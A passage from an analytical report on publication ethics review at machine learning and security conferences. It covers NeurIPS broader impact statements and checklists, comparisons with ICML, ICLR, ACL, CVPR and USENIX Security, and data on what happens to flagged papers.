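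The papers were easy to recognise. Opponents objected to what others might do with the results, or to the chance of a laboratory accident, but nobody accused the researchers of mistreating people or lying about their methods. Supporters replied that health officials could watch for the same mutations in wild viruses. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. In March the advisory board reviewed revised versions and reversed its position, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within three months.

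In January 2012, leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day halt to this kind of experiment, but the halt lasted about a year. They stopped because of public alarm and the threat of regulation; no journal had rejected their work. When the US government wanted a longer pause in 2014, it withheld funding.

### How the cases compare

The table sets the cases against the six premises of the argument about superintelligence.

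| Premise | Lena | Withdrawn datasets | Transplants | Minority DNA | Bird flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One picture | Named datasets | Organs from prisoners | DNA taken without free consent | Two papers |
| Recognition | Immediate | Easy for originals, hard for copies | Missing facts are visible, the donors' fate is not | Needs outside investigation | Immediate |
| Agreement | Broad by 2024 | Divided on withdrawal as a remedy | Broad in principle, weak in enforcement | Divided on a boycott | Divided |
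| Effect | Authors must change pictures | Use continued for at least months | Fuller declarations, unclear effect on hospitals | Retractions, but new studies followed | Delay and a temporary halt |
| No bypass | Hardly matters | Copies stayed online | Many other journals | Other journals | A conference talk came first |
| Reach | Strong | Weak over private collections | Weak over hospitals | Weak over police | Strong over both teams |

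The Lena case fits the hypothesis best, but complying was easy, and that probably mattered more than the lack of other journals. The datasets and transplant papers suggest that a visible offence is not enough to get work refused. Both passed review for years because reviewers either did not know what to look for or did not look.

Forensic genetics is evidence against the hypothesis, because journals retracted a substantial share of the papers even though they looked proper and their authors had vouched for them. Moreau had the persistence and specialist knowledge that ordinary reviewers lacked. Outsiders could try the same with AI research, and some have already petitioned against individual papers. But Moreau could point to people whose rights the research had probably violated, and editors could ask for consent forms. A critic of a new training method would have no existing victims to point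 to, and editors would have no comparable document to request.

The bird flu case is the closest precedent for refusing work that might lead to uncontrolled superintelligence, since the objection concerned later use. The precedent is discouraging because disagreement among experts was enough to defeat the attempt, even though the dangerous result was obvious, only two papers were involved, and both teams wanted to publish in leading journals. A paper on more efficient training would be harder to identify as dangerous, and it would be one among thousands.

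The transplant and DNA cases raise a further difficulty, because publication was a by-product of the work. Hospitals transplant organs to treat patients, and police collect DNA to identify people. If a journal refuses their papers, they still have their main reason to continue. The same would be true of a company that builds more capable AI to sell it.

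## The NeurIPS broader impact statement and how far it was softened

The journals that retracted transplant and DNA papers acted on abuses that someone else had already exposed. In 2020 NeurIPS tried to reach authors earlier and more widely by requiring everyone who submitted a paper to write about its consequences. It kept that requirement for one year and then replaced it with a checklist. The change clearly reduced what authors had to write, but the conference strengthened other parts of the process at the same time.

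### The 2020 requirement

In its *Call For Papers* (2020), NeurIPS told authors to include "a statement of the potential broader impact of their work", covering "its ethical aspects and future societal consequences". Authors were to discuss both good and bad outcomes. The statement went on extra pages and did not count toward the eight pages of content.

Some authors could leave the section nearly empty. In its FAQ, NeurIPS (2020) allowed authors to write "not applicable" if their work was very theoretical or "general enough that there is no particular application foreseen". It also supplied a sentence for theoretical work with no foreseeable impact: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". On a plain reading, the exemption for general work covered research on general capability, such as a better way to train language models, although such a method may have wider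 consequences than any single application.

Under NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), reviewers judged whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact of the work, answering yes, no or partially. They separately marked whether the paper raised ethical concerns, for example because it reinforced unfair bias or had "a primary purpose of harm or injury". NeurIPS told them to keep such concerns out of their scores. If the area chair agreed with an ethics flag, reviewers with expertise in both ethics and machine learning would look at the paper.

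According to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), communications chair Michael Littman said that a flagged paper would be accepted only if these specialists also assessed it positively. Littman expected the statements to appear only in the final versions of papers, but NeurIPS later told authors to include them in the versions submitted for review.

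The ethics advisers received 13 of that year's more than 9,400 submissions, or about one in 700. Prunkl and colleagues, who draw on the program chairs' analysis of the reviewing, report that the conference sent the advisers only flagged papers with strong technical reviews. NeurIPS rejected four of the 13 and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the broader impact section or removed problematic datasets. The other two presumably passed without conditions.

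### Whether a paper could fail on ethics alone

*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, a later paper by Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, states that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021. This is hard to reconcile with the four rejections.

The program chairs' own rules contradict this. All four signed the call for papers, which warned that NeurIPS might reject a submission for ethical considerations "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". VentureBeat's *AI Weekly NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) also describes the four papers as rejected on ethical grounds. Those papers had strong technical reviews, so they are unlikely to have been rejected for another reason. The 2021 chairs also did not present the power to reject papers on ethical grounds as new when they announced that ethics reviews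 would continue.

The confusion probably comes from a narrower promise. NeurIPS told authors who asked that it could not reject a paper solely on the basis of its broader impact section. It could still reject a paper for an ethical problem in the work. The promise had limits in practice, because some of the conditional acceptances required a better statement.

Hecht and his colleagues wanted reviewers to reject papers for misrepresenting their impacts, not for the harm itself. The NeurIPS rules reversed these priorities. Reviewers could reject a paper about a harmful system even if its author had carefully disclosed the dangers, but they could not reject a paper about a harmless theorem because its impact statement was two careless lines.

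### What authors wrote

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and analysed them mostly by computer. The mean length was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138. The researchers read every statement of 60 words or fewer to find authors who had in effect opted out. They counted 185 opt-outs (10%), of which 45 were judgement calls. About a quarter of papers in theory and in optimisation opted out, compared with 2% of papers on applications. NeurIPS had given theory authors an easy way to avoid writing a statement, but three-quarters of theory papers still attempted one.

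It was harder to measure whether authors admitted any harm. Ashurst and colleagues searched for synonyms of "negative", excluding negated uses, and found at least one in 80% of statements. Synonyms of "positive" appeared in 90%. The gap was wider between synonyms of "strength" (60%) and "limitation" (37%). The researchers call the method a crude proxy. An author can describe a harm without using a synonym of "negative", or use one only in passing.

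Nanayakkara and colleagues instead read a sample of 300 statements and sorted their contents into themes. According to Ashurst and colleagues' summary, 24% of the statements discussed bias, 21% robustness and reliability, and 19% privacy. The environment and interpretability each came up in 10%, and labour in 6%. Robustness and interpretability are properties of a model more than effects on people. Some authors wrote only about the benefits to their own technical field, while others denied that their work had any negative impact or mentioned one very briefly.

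Researchers' accounts suggest why many statements were thin. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, 74% of whom had submitted to NeurIPS that year. Most of those who submitted had spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84% had written it without help from outside their team. More than three-quarters believed that the conference had not taken the statements into account at all, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them. One respondent likened writing the statement to writing fiction.

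Opinion was mixed. Of the 50 respondents, 44% thought that "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement, and some valued being made to think. The survey reached people through social media and research mailing lists, so the respondents may not resemble NeurIPS authors as a whole. But their suspicion that the statements hardly mattered was reasonable, since NeurIPS had promised not to reject a paper for its statement alone.

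### Long-term and catastrophic risk

None of these studies reports how many statements mentioned long-term or catastrophic risk, but the word counts that Ashurst and colleagues published set a rough upper limit. Their list of the 30 most frequent words about societal impact runs from "impact", with 872 uses, to "safety", with 202. "Catastrophic", "existential" and "extinction" are not on the list, so each appeared at most about 200 times in 1,898 statements, and probably far less often. "Safety" appeared in at most about 11% of statements, and the word also covers the ordinary safety of cars and robots. The areas of impact that Ashurst and colleagues cite from Nanayakkara's sample do not include catastrophe either.

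The longest statement, at 4,337 words, appeared in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper in which OpenAI introduced its language model GPT-3. Its authors did not use the exemption for general work, though few papers at the 2020 conference did as much to advance general capability. Some of them contributed mainly by analysing ethical questions, and the paper won one of the conference's best paper awards. According to Ashurst and colleagues, the statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Requiring a broader impact statement could therefore produce a serious effort from a frontier company without making loss of control one of the main subjects.

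The 2021 papers were similar. Liu and colleagues read 231 impact statements from that year and repeatedly found the same few malicious uses, such as faked videos, fake news and surveillance. One paper raised biochemical weapons. Another, the closest example they quote to a concern about control, discussed misalignment between people and AI systems and suggested using data on human preferences to adjust trained systems before release.

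### The 2021 checklist

The next program chairs removed the separate section. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that they had read the conference's survey of authors, followed a workshop on broader impacts and talked to researchers inside and outside the field, and had concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how to discuss it. They also hoped authors would think about these matters while writing the paper, which is easier with a list of questions in the template than with a section at the end. Ashurst and colleagues suspect that the backlash on social media contributed to the change.

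Authors had to say in the checklist whether they had discussed any potential negative societal impacts. They could answer "no" to some questions, and the chairs said this was not grounds for rejection. The chairs also promised to tell reviewers to reward authors for being open about harms and limitations. Their examples of harm were disinformation, surveillance, the environmental impact of training huge models, and problems with fairness, privacy and security.

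NeurIPS's new rules asked specifically about negative impacts, so authors could no longer comply by listing benefits. But any discussion of harm now counted towards the page limit. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra space for societal impact, though authors could use it for another experiment instead.

Most papers accepted in 2021 did not discuss their societal impact. Liu and colleagues searched the papers and their appendices for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 of them, or 32.9%. The year before, 90% had made at least some attempt at one. The search could have missed discussions that used other words, but the researchers read a dozen of the papers without a match and found none.

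There is little sign that making the discussion voluntary led to better statements, which might have made up for a drop in their number. The median length in the main text fell from 136 words to 113. In the sample of 231, only 11% proposed a way to reduce the harm they described, and five papers had carried one out. Authors often left the problem to users of the method, or argued that their paper added nothing to the known risks of its subfield.

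### The 2021 ethics review

NeurIPS expanded its ethics review the same year. It recruited 105 ethics reviewers and sent them every flagged paper, whether or not the paper was likely to be accepted on technical grounds. Deborah Raji, one of the two chairs of the process, had told VentureBeat in 2020 that the broader impact requirement was a step in the right direction.

*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%. Of these, 250 received at least one ethics review. The program chairs accepted eight papers on ethical conditions, which all eight met, and rejected one paper on ethical grounds. In a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, ten papers were flagged, and one of them was rejected partly for ethical reasons.

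The single rejection in the main track happened because the organisers decided that the authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions. They did not say that the subject was unacceptable, so the case set no clear precedent against a particular kind of research.

The technical reviewers flagged papers inconsistently. Only eight papers were flagged by more than one reviewer. The best test was the experiment in which two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 and the other's flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an expected overlap of less than one paper, so the reviewers were responding to something real, but each group missed most of what the other flagged.

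Reviewers used some ethics flags to report poorly presented results rather than ethical concerns. They also failed to flag some papers that they should have, including some on surveillance and others that used withdrawn datasets. The organisers found these late in the process by searching the submissions for keywords. This method works for distinctive terms such as dataset names, but a search for a common word like "training" would return a large share of the submissions.

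Specialists also disagreed often, even about papers that someone had already singled out. Based on figures from Bengio and colleagues for papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers saw an ethical issue in about 39% of cases, neither did in about 35%, and they split on the remaining 26%.

The form let technical reviewers flag seven kinds of concern. The most common were inappropriate applications (52 papers), privacy and security (51), and research integrity (47). The others were bias, research practice, legal compliance, and inadequate evaluation of data and algorithms. The form had no category for large gains in general capability, so a reviewer worried about one would have had to file it under applications and impact, where the example given was human rights.

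Liu and colleagues analysed the 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. Two-thirds recommended adding something to the paper, usually more discussion or documentation, and only 6% recommended removing anything. Some reviewers argued that a problem shared by a whole field should not count against one paper. One said this about image generators that people could misuse, and another about large image datasets of doubtful origin. Others wanted authors to address shared problems anyway.

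This reasoning would excuse most work on general capability. A paper usually adds a small improvement to methods that many groups are developing, so its authors can say with some justification that the danger does not come from them in particular. A venue that always accepts this defence can criticise a field's direction in its ethics reviews while publishing every paper that moves the field that way.

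### From the draft code to the 2026 rules

In 2022 the organisers invited 328 people to help with ethics review, and again said the reviews were not designed to be "punitive or exclusionary". NeurIPS (2022) also released the first draft of a provisional code of ethics. The organisers sent plagiarism cases to the program chairs. This corrected a mistake in the 2021 form, which had listed plagiarism as an example of an ethical issue.

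NeurIPS added the Code of Ethics to its rules in 2023, giving authors and ethics reviewers a written standard for the treatment of research participants, the use of data and the consequences of the work. Its passage on safety covers physical harm and weapons. In the checklist, however, NeurIPS softened its question about negative impacts, which now began with "if appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper", according to Jessica Hullman's *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024).

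NeurIPS had required authors to complete the checklist since 2021, and by 2024 it had added a clear penalty, stated in the paper template, of desk rejection for any paper without it. Authors also had to include the completed checklist in the final version so that readers could see the answers, which NeurIPS had only encouraged in 2021.

Under the 2026 rules, authors still do not need to include a broader impact section, and answering "no" on the checklist is typically not grounds for rejection. Ethics reviewers still cannot reject a paper, but the program chairs can in extreme cases.

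### Where the rules became weaker and stronger

The table compares the rules on four measures.

| Measure | 2020 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What authors must write | A statement on good and bad effects, with an opt-out | Checklist answers | Checklist answers |
| Who reads it | Technical reviewers, and ethics advisers for 13 papers | Technical reviewers, and ethics reviewers for 250 papers | Technical reviewers, and ethics reviewers for some flagged papers |
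| What NeurIPS can refuse | Work with ethical problems, but not a paper for its statement alone | Work with ethical problems, in extreme cases | The same, and any paper without a checklist |
| What becomes public | The statement in each accepted paper | Any discussion the authors include, and ethics reviews of accepted papers | The checklist and any discussion in each accepted paper |

The duty to write about broader impact became much weaker. In 2020, authors had to address it in the paper, where colleagues would see it, even if they wrote only one sentence. Now they can just answer a checklist question. The checklist still has some value, since every author team has to consider the question each time it submits, and a false answer is easier to criticise than no answer.

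In the first year, a paper reached the ethics advisers only if a reviewer flagged it, the area chair agreed and the technical reviews were strong. In 2021 one flag was enough, and almost twenty times as many papers received ethics reviews. But the ethics specialists' formal authority seems to have shrunk. Littman had described their approval as necessary for acceptance, whereas the 2021 chairs stated that ethics reviewers had no authority to reject papers.

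NeurIPS kept the power to reject papers on ethical grounds throughout, though its organisers now describe this as a last resort. It used that power four times in 2020 and once in the main track in 2021, which is too few to show a trend. The later threat of desk rejection is stricter, but it applies to papers that leave out a form, so a paper describing a dangerous project can pass this check by including every answer.

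Authors published fewer discussions of harm after 2020, but in 2021 outsiders could read the ethics reviews of accepted papers for the first time. Liu and colleagues note that the reviews of 215 rejected papers were not public. This selection is awkward for a professional norm, because researchers mostly see cases in which a paper raised concerns and the conference published it anyway.

### Education or enforcement

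The milder rules fit the organisers' stated aims. Bengio and colleagues wrote that ethics reviews were, at this early stage, "educational, not prohibitive", and that they wanted to prompt reflection rather than police submissions. This is why they sent even weak papers to ethics reviewers. Reviewing papers that were going to be rejected anyway would not have helped keep harmful work out of the conference, but their authors could use the advice in their next project.

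There is a good argument for this approach in a field without settled standards. The reviewers disagreed with one another in 2021, so under a stricter system a paper's acceptance could have depended on who happened to review it. Punishing authors for the harms they disclose also discourages disclosure. Prunkl and colleagues warned that researchers who found the exercise burdensome or punitive might turn against responsible research in general, and that the community could split along political or institutional lines.

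Liu and colleagues found that when authors replied to an ethics review that suggested changes, they were always open to making at least some of those changes. But authors replied to only 31% of the ethics reviews submitted that year, and those who did reply had an obvious reason to sound cooperative, because the conference was still deciding on their papers. Liu and colleagues point out that the organisers checked whether authors had made the changes only for the eight papers whose acceptance was conditional.

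Critics doubted from the start that authors would learn much by writing about impacts. Roger Grosse, a machine learning researcher in Toronto, complained that the 2020 policy would trivialise important issues, VentureBeat reported. Joe Redmon, who created a widely used system for detecting objects in images, had given up computer vision research over its possible harms. He believed that hardly any work on facial recognition would be published if people took its broader impact seriously. If Redmon was right, strict enforcement would have closed a large area of research, and a conference was unlikely to do that through a paragraph at the end of each paper.

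Hullman, who studied the statements with Nanayakkara, argues that the requirement gave authors the wrong incentives. They have little reason to be frank about the harms of their own work, most have no training in social questions, and they often write the passage at the last minute, after the research is finished. Hullman proposes that they discuss impacts alongside related work and cite existing criticism, since authors already know how to review literature and expect reviewers to object to omissions. A commenter on the post replied that this would only lead to token citations, with everyone copying the same few critical papers.

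Hullman's proposal would suit topics with an established critical literature, such as facial recognition. It would also give researchers working on general capability something to cite about loss of control, which few of the 2020 statements seem to have considered. But they could all cite the same warning about AI in general without saying whether their own method made the danger worse.

The same commenter wanted evidence before anyone asked authors for more work, and proposed exempting a random half of NeurIPS papers from the requirement and comparing the two groups' effects a year later. NeurIPS has already used randomised experiments to test its acceptance decisions. A year is probably too short to see a paper's effect on society, but it might be long enough to see whether authors who had to write about harm chose different projects next.

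## How ICML, ICLR, ACL and CVPR differ from NeurIPS

NeurIPS dropped the broader impact statement after one year, but ICML still requires one, in almost the same words. The other large conferences also borrowed from NeurIPS, each at a different time, and edited what they took. An author who sends one paper to several venues may therefore have to write a statement for one, fill in a checklist for another and write nothing for a third. The table compares the rules and includes USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, as a stricter example.

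| Venue | What authors must write | What becomes public | Who flags a paper | Who assesses the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Checklist answers | Checklists and reviews of accepted papers | Technical reviewers | Ethics reviewers |
| ICML | An impact statement, often just a stock text | Statements and reviews of accepted papers | Reviewers and area chairs | An ethics review committee |
| ICLR | Nothing, but they may add an ethics statement | All submissions and reviews | Reviewers | The chairs, who read the reviews |
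| ACL | Checklist answers | Checklists of accepted papers | Reviewers and area chairs | Ethics chairs, then ethics reviewers |
| CVPR | A discussion of any significant harm, which reviewers cannot insist on | Accepted papers, never the reviews | Reviewers | An ethics committee |
| USENIX Security | An ethics section | The section in each accepted paper | Reviewers | A research ethics committee |

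At all six, the program chairs make the final decision, and ethics specialists only advise them. ICML reserves rejection on ethical grounds for "extreme cases" and CVPR for "exceptional circumstances".

### What authors must write

ICML's impact statement goes in a separate section at the end of the paper and doesn't count toward the eight-page limit. ICML still refers authors to a post written for NeurIPS 2020 for advice on writing it. If a paper's likely effects are only the well-established ones of advancing machine learning, its authors can copy a stock text. The first sentence is "This paper presents work whose goal is to advance the field of machine learning." The second begins "There are many potential societal consequences of our work" and ends "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here."

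Under its 2026 rules, ICML still lets authors use these 33 words verbatim, but it warns that the statement will be apparent if someone later flags the paper. The sentence NeurIPS supplied for theoretical work in 2020 denied any foreseeable consequence, whereas ICML's acknowledges many consequences without naming any. ICML's version is more honest, but it fits almost any paper on a general method, including one on cheaper training for large language models.

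At ICLR, authors write an ethics statement only if they feel that their paper raises questions under the conference's code of ethics. This leaves the decision to the people with the most to lose from drawing attention to a problem. The statement can be up to a page long and doesn't count toward the page limit. ICLR lists possible topics, including research on people, the release of datasets, bias, privacy, conflicts of interest, and "potentially harmful insights, methodologies and applications". The conference has kept the same optional statement for 2027.

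The Association for Computational Linguistics runs several conferences, including ACL, EMNLP and regional meetings. They share a reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review, which has authors complete the Responsible NLP (natural language processing) checklist. The checklist is based largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist. Authors may answer "no" if they justify it, for example when they could not find a dataset's licence, but ACL Rolling Review desk-rejects papers whose authors systematically fail to give reasons or point to the relevant sections.

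Until 2025, only the people handling a paper saw its authors' answers to the Responsible NLP Checklist. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that EMNLP, and later the other ACL conferences, would publish the answers with accepted papers. The organisers hoped that authors would think harder about answers their colleagues could read. NeurIPS already required authors to include its checklist in the final version of their papers.

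CVPR gives authors and reviewers different instructions about discussing negative impacts. It tells authors that they should discuss these impacts whenever they are significant or reviewers might think they are. It tells reviewers that the discussion is only encouraged, that there is no formal policy "(yet)", and that they should not reject a paper solely because the discussion is missing. An author who reads both documents will learn that the discussion is optional in practice, as it was in 2022, when CVPR first formally tried to address these questions.

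### From a flag to a decision

An ICML reviewer who flags a paper must explain the concern and pick the expertise an ethics reviewer would need, such as privacy or human rights. The categories come from ICML's *Research Ethics*. That policy and a separate page on conduct in peer review replaced an older policy, *Publication Ethics*, but the passages on research hardly changed. Under both versions, authors need not deal comprehensively with speculative uses of general-purpose methods, and suspected plagiarism and similar misconduct go straight to the program chairs so that ethics reviewers can concentrate on the research.

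ICML's reviewers can also act on an ethical concern through their scores. The two highest scores are for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations, and ICML lists such considerations as a possible reason for giving either of the two lowest. NeurIPS told its reviewers in 2020 not to let ethical concerns affect their scores. An ICML reviewer can therefore help get a paper rejected on ethical grounds even if the ethics committee never sees it, and the rejection would look much like any other.

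ACL handles ethics more formally. It uses the 2018 code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and treats violations as inconsistent with ACL membership. Under ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, ethics reviewers must tie each objection to a provision of the code and suggest a remedy. They should not rely on national law. The guidelines' examples of bad reviews include an objection that a paper's annotators earned less than the British minimum wage, which does not apply elsewhere.

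The guidelines define a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of language research. This definition protects authors from a reviewer's personal convictions. It also makes it hard to object to common practices in the field, including work to make models more capable.

Reviewers often misuse the ethics flag. *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024) reported that most flags came without any justification and that many others were complaints about missing sections. ACL's ethics chairs therefore screen flagged papers before they assign ethics reviewers. FAccT, by contrast, doesn't require reviewers to supply evidence for a concern; they only have to judge whether an expert should look at the paper.

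According to ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook*, the ethics chairs for the 2025 conference aimed to have at least 150 ethics reviewers, screen flagged papers within 48 hours and give each paper two ethics reviews where possible. If the program chairs accept a paper conditionally, ethics reviewers check it again before the final version is published.

ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences* records the outcomes. The table leaves out conferences whose entries are incomplete, contradictory or counted differently. NAACL and EACL are the North American and European meetings.

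| Conference | Flagged | Reviewed | Conditionally accepted | Refused on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2020 | 15 | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 113 | 15 | 4 |
| ACL 2021 | 247 | 195 | 28 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2022 | 150 | 44 | 15 | 0 |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |
| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

ACL 2025 rejected about one in 15 of the papers that its ethics reviewers read, while the NeurIPS main track rejected one of 250 in 2021. ACL seems more willing to reject papers after ethics review, although these figures come from different years and different sets of papers.

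Reports of zero rejections through ethics review are weak evidence that ethical concerns had no effect on decisions. In 2021 the ethics reviewers recommended rejecting two papers, but both were rejected on technical grounds first. An area chair also rejected a paper for ethical reasons during ordinary review, and the ethics chairs let the decision stand because they did not want to set a precedent that only an ethics review could lead to such a rejection. The ethics chair of EACL 2026 did not meet the program chairs until after they had notified authors, and thought that some area chairs might have used the ethics reviews without saying so.

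### Ethics committees at security conferences

Security researchers often study attacks by carrying them out, so their experiments can harm people who never agreed to take part. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski et al., 2026) examines how the four leading security conferences deal with this risk, based on 99 calls for papers and interviews with ten senior and ten junior researchers.

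The debate began in the 2000s, partly over whether researchers could infiltrate botnets (networks of hijacked computers). In 2012 it led to the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for research on information technology. USENIX Security added a sentence on ethics to its call for papers in 2013, and the other three conferences had followed by 2017.

In 2021, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted a paper for which researchers had deliberately submitted flawed code to Linux without asking its developers. The symposium and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees the next year. Nine of the 20 interviewees mentioned the Linux paper as a reason for the growing concern with ethics, though one thought it had only sped up a change already under way. Some also attributed the concern to the conferences' growth, because programme committees could no longer meet in a single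 room and discuss every submission, as they once had.

When a reviewer flags a paper, one or two committee members read it, put questions to the authors through the submission system and make a recommendation, but they cannot reject it. In 2025 USENIX Security added philosophers to its committee and paired them with technical members. One of the four conferences, CCS, has no central committee and leaves flagged papers to the chairs of its subject tracks.

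USENIX Security went further in 2025 by requiring an ethics section in every paper and allowing an extra page for it. In the first cycle, it turned away more than 20% of submissions, mainly because the section was missing. One chair told Hantke and colleagues that almost everyone the chair had talked to hated the rule. Two junior researchers had copied their sections from other papers or had a language model write them. Yet more than half of the interviewees found that ethics sections helped them reflect on their research, and one had thought more about ethics for USENIX than for any other conference.

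There were few interviewees, and researchers who care about ethics were probably more willing to talk. Even so, the first cycle is good evidence that a leading conference can enforce an unpopular rule, though it enforced only the presence of a section, which a program chair can check in seconds. The interviewees also wanted conferences to reject unethical research, however impressive the results. One chair argued that if conferences never did, people inclined to act unethically would have no reason to stop. But the interviewees were mostly thinking of harm done during a study or by publishing a security flaw, not harm from what others might build years later.

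### Why the rules differ

Conferences copy one another's guidelines. CVPR adapted its 2022 guidelines from those of NeurIPS 2021, and its 2026 guidelines from the 2025 guidelines of CVPR and another vision conference. ECML PKDD's *Ethics* (2026), the code of a European machine learning conference, drew on ICLR's code, which drew on an adaptation of the ACM's. Copying saves volunteers work and makes the codes similar. But organisers copy whatever version is current and seldom check for later changes, which is how ICML kept a requirement that NeurIPS dropped. They also copy omissions, so a subject's absence from several codes doesn't show that each conference independently judged it unimportant.

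New program chairs arrive each year and often change the rules. Half of the security researchers complained that guidelines changed every year, even at the same conference. One senior researcher thought chairs ran too many experiments without evaluating them. NeurIPS (2026) used an open sign-up form to recruit this year's ethics reviewers, who each review up to five papers.

ACL has more continuity because it appointed a standing ethics committee in 2021 to keep the process consistent across its conferences. The committee was set up with three co-chairs serving five years and six members serving three. But its members are volunteers, and for the last two months of 2024 only the co-chairs were on it. Its task is to give guidance on what counts as ethical research rather than "making value judgments", which it would have to do to call a research goal disreputable.

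Some differences reflect the subject of the research. ACL's checklist covers the pay and consent of people who label text, while security conferences have detailed expectations about warning a company before publishing a flaw in its product. Computer vision can identify or track people, so surveillance is prominent in CVPR's guidelines. Subject matter does not explain why CVPR asks less of authors than ICML does. CVPR concedes that its community has emphasized societal harm less than other communities have.

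### Taking a refused paper elsewhere

An author whose paper is rejected at one conference can submit it to another. An interviewee in Hantke and colleagues' study had seen one of the four security conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it.

When a rejected paper is resubmitted to a second conference, that conference usually has no way of knowing what objections the first reviewers raised. Of the main machine learning conferences, only ICLR publishes the reviews of every rejected paper, and the rules of anonymous review discourage reviewers from looking for them. ICML asks reviewers not to seek out material that could reveal who wrote a paper, and CVPR tells them not to search for preprints to identify the authors. A reviewer who follows these rules may therefore miss a published objection that is easy to find.

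Conferences do exchange information about cheating. CVPR reports duplicate submissions to the other venue involved. Its 2026 chairs also planned to share statistics on reviewers' quality and punctuality with related conferences. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the organisers collect the names of people who have violated ethics standards and may give them to other conferences or journals on request. That page is about conduct such as fraud and collusion, so it presumably does not cover an honest author whose project seemed dangerous to reviewers.

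ACL has partly closed the gap within its own field by having authors submit to a shared pool, ACL Rolling Review, and then take the completed reviews to whichever ACL conference they choose. Authors can still avoid those reviews by submitting to ICLR or NeurIPS, which publish plenty of research on language models.

Two of the security researchers were not worried about rejected papers appearing elsewhere, because publications in lesser venues had "basically no impact" and did little for a career. That reasoning holds only if the other leading conferences also reject the paper. Some authors also have legitimate reasons to resubmit. Some will have fixed the problem, and others will have been unlucky with their reviewers and can find the nearest thing to an appeal at a second conference.

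### Common rules or variety

The leading conferences in a field share many authors and reviewers, so common rules would spare people from learning a new set for each deadline. Common rules would also make it harder for authors to find a more lenient venue. Researchers learn a professional norm more easily when they meet the same expectation everywhere. Hantke and colleagues' interviewees rated the idea of a single ethics board for all four security conferences 4 out of 5 on average, although the interviewers had told them to ignore feasibility.

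Several people doubted that a joint board would be workable. The conferences belong to different organisations, so it is unclear who would pay for the board or answer for its decisions, and few volunteers could keep to several conferences' timetables at once. Some preferred a joint body that would write general principles and leave individual cases to each conference, much as ACL's committee does for its own meetings. Hantke and colleagues also favour this, and suggest publishing anonymised refusals so that researchers can see where the limits are.

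Differences between conferences' rules have advantages. Common rules designed for experiments on people would suit theorists badly, and one theorist in the study struggled to fit their work into any of the available categories. Ethical traditions also differ between countries. Conferences that try different rules can learn which ones work, but only if somebody compares the results. A mistake by a single board could exclude sound research from every leading venue at once.

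That danger is a strong reason for conferences not to refuse papers jointly, but a much weaker reason not to share information about them. Chairs could, for instance, pass on the ethics reviews of a refused paper and leave the next conference free to disagree. Authors could then no longer rely on a fresh start, but one reviewer's mistaken flag might follow a paper from conference to conference.

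## What ethics review and checklists change in practice

A good way to test whether rejection changes what researchers do is to look at what authors have changed by the time they resubmit a rejected paper.

Ethics review could change the paper, for example by prompting researchers to add a paragraph on misuse. It could change the project, including the data they collect, the method they develop and whether they continue. It could also change what colleagues regard as normal, so that people who never receive an ethics flag avoid the same kind of work. Studies of checklists and impact statements measure the effect on papers, and Nishi and colleagues also looked for changes in projects. None of these studies measures the effect on norms directly.

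### Flagged papers after rejection

Nishi and colleagues found ethics flags on 2,498 of the 47,893 ICLR submissions they collected. The number of flagged submissions per year rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, or about 5.6% of that year's submissions. Part of the rise is due to the conference's growth.

Of the papers flagged at ICLR, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers looked for later public versions of these in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications. Titles and co-authors often change between versions, so the researchers read 601 likely pairs and kept 446. For each pair they kept, they found the concern in the original review and compared the parts of the two versions that it affected. They classed consent, oversight and data release as procedures, and data, models and experimental design as methods.

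| Change related to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34.3% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

In 370 papers (83%), the authors either ignored the concern or changed only how they wrote about it. In the other 76 (17%), they changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing identifying details from data, getting approval from a review board or adding a safety evaluation. Those 76 are only a third of the 229 papers whose authors visibly responded to the concern.

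Narrowing a paper's claims or describing a method's limits more frankly helps readers and may discourage someone from using the method where it would do harm, but it doesn't change the method itself.

### Concessions that disappeared

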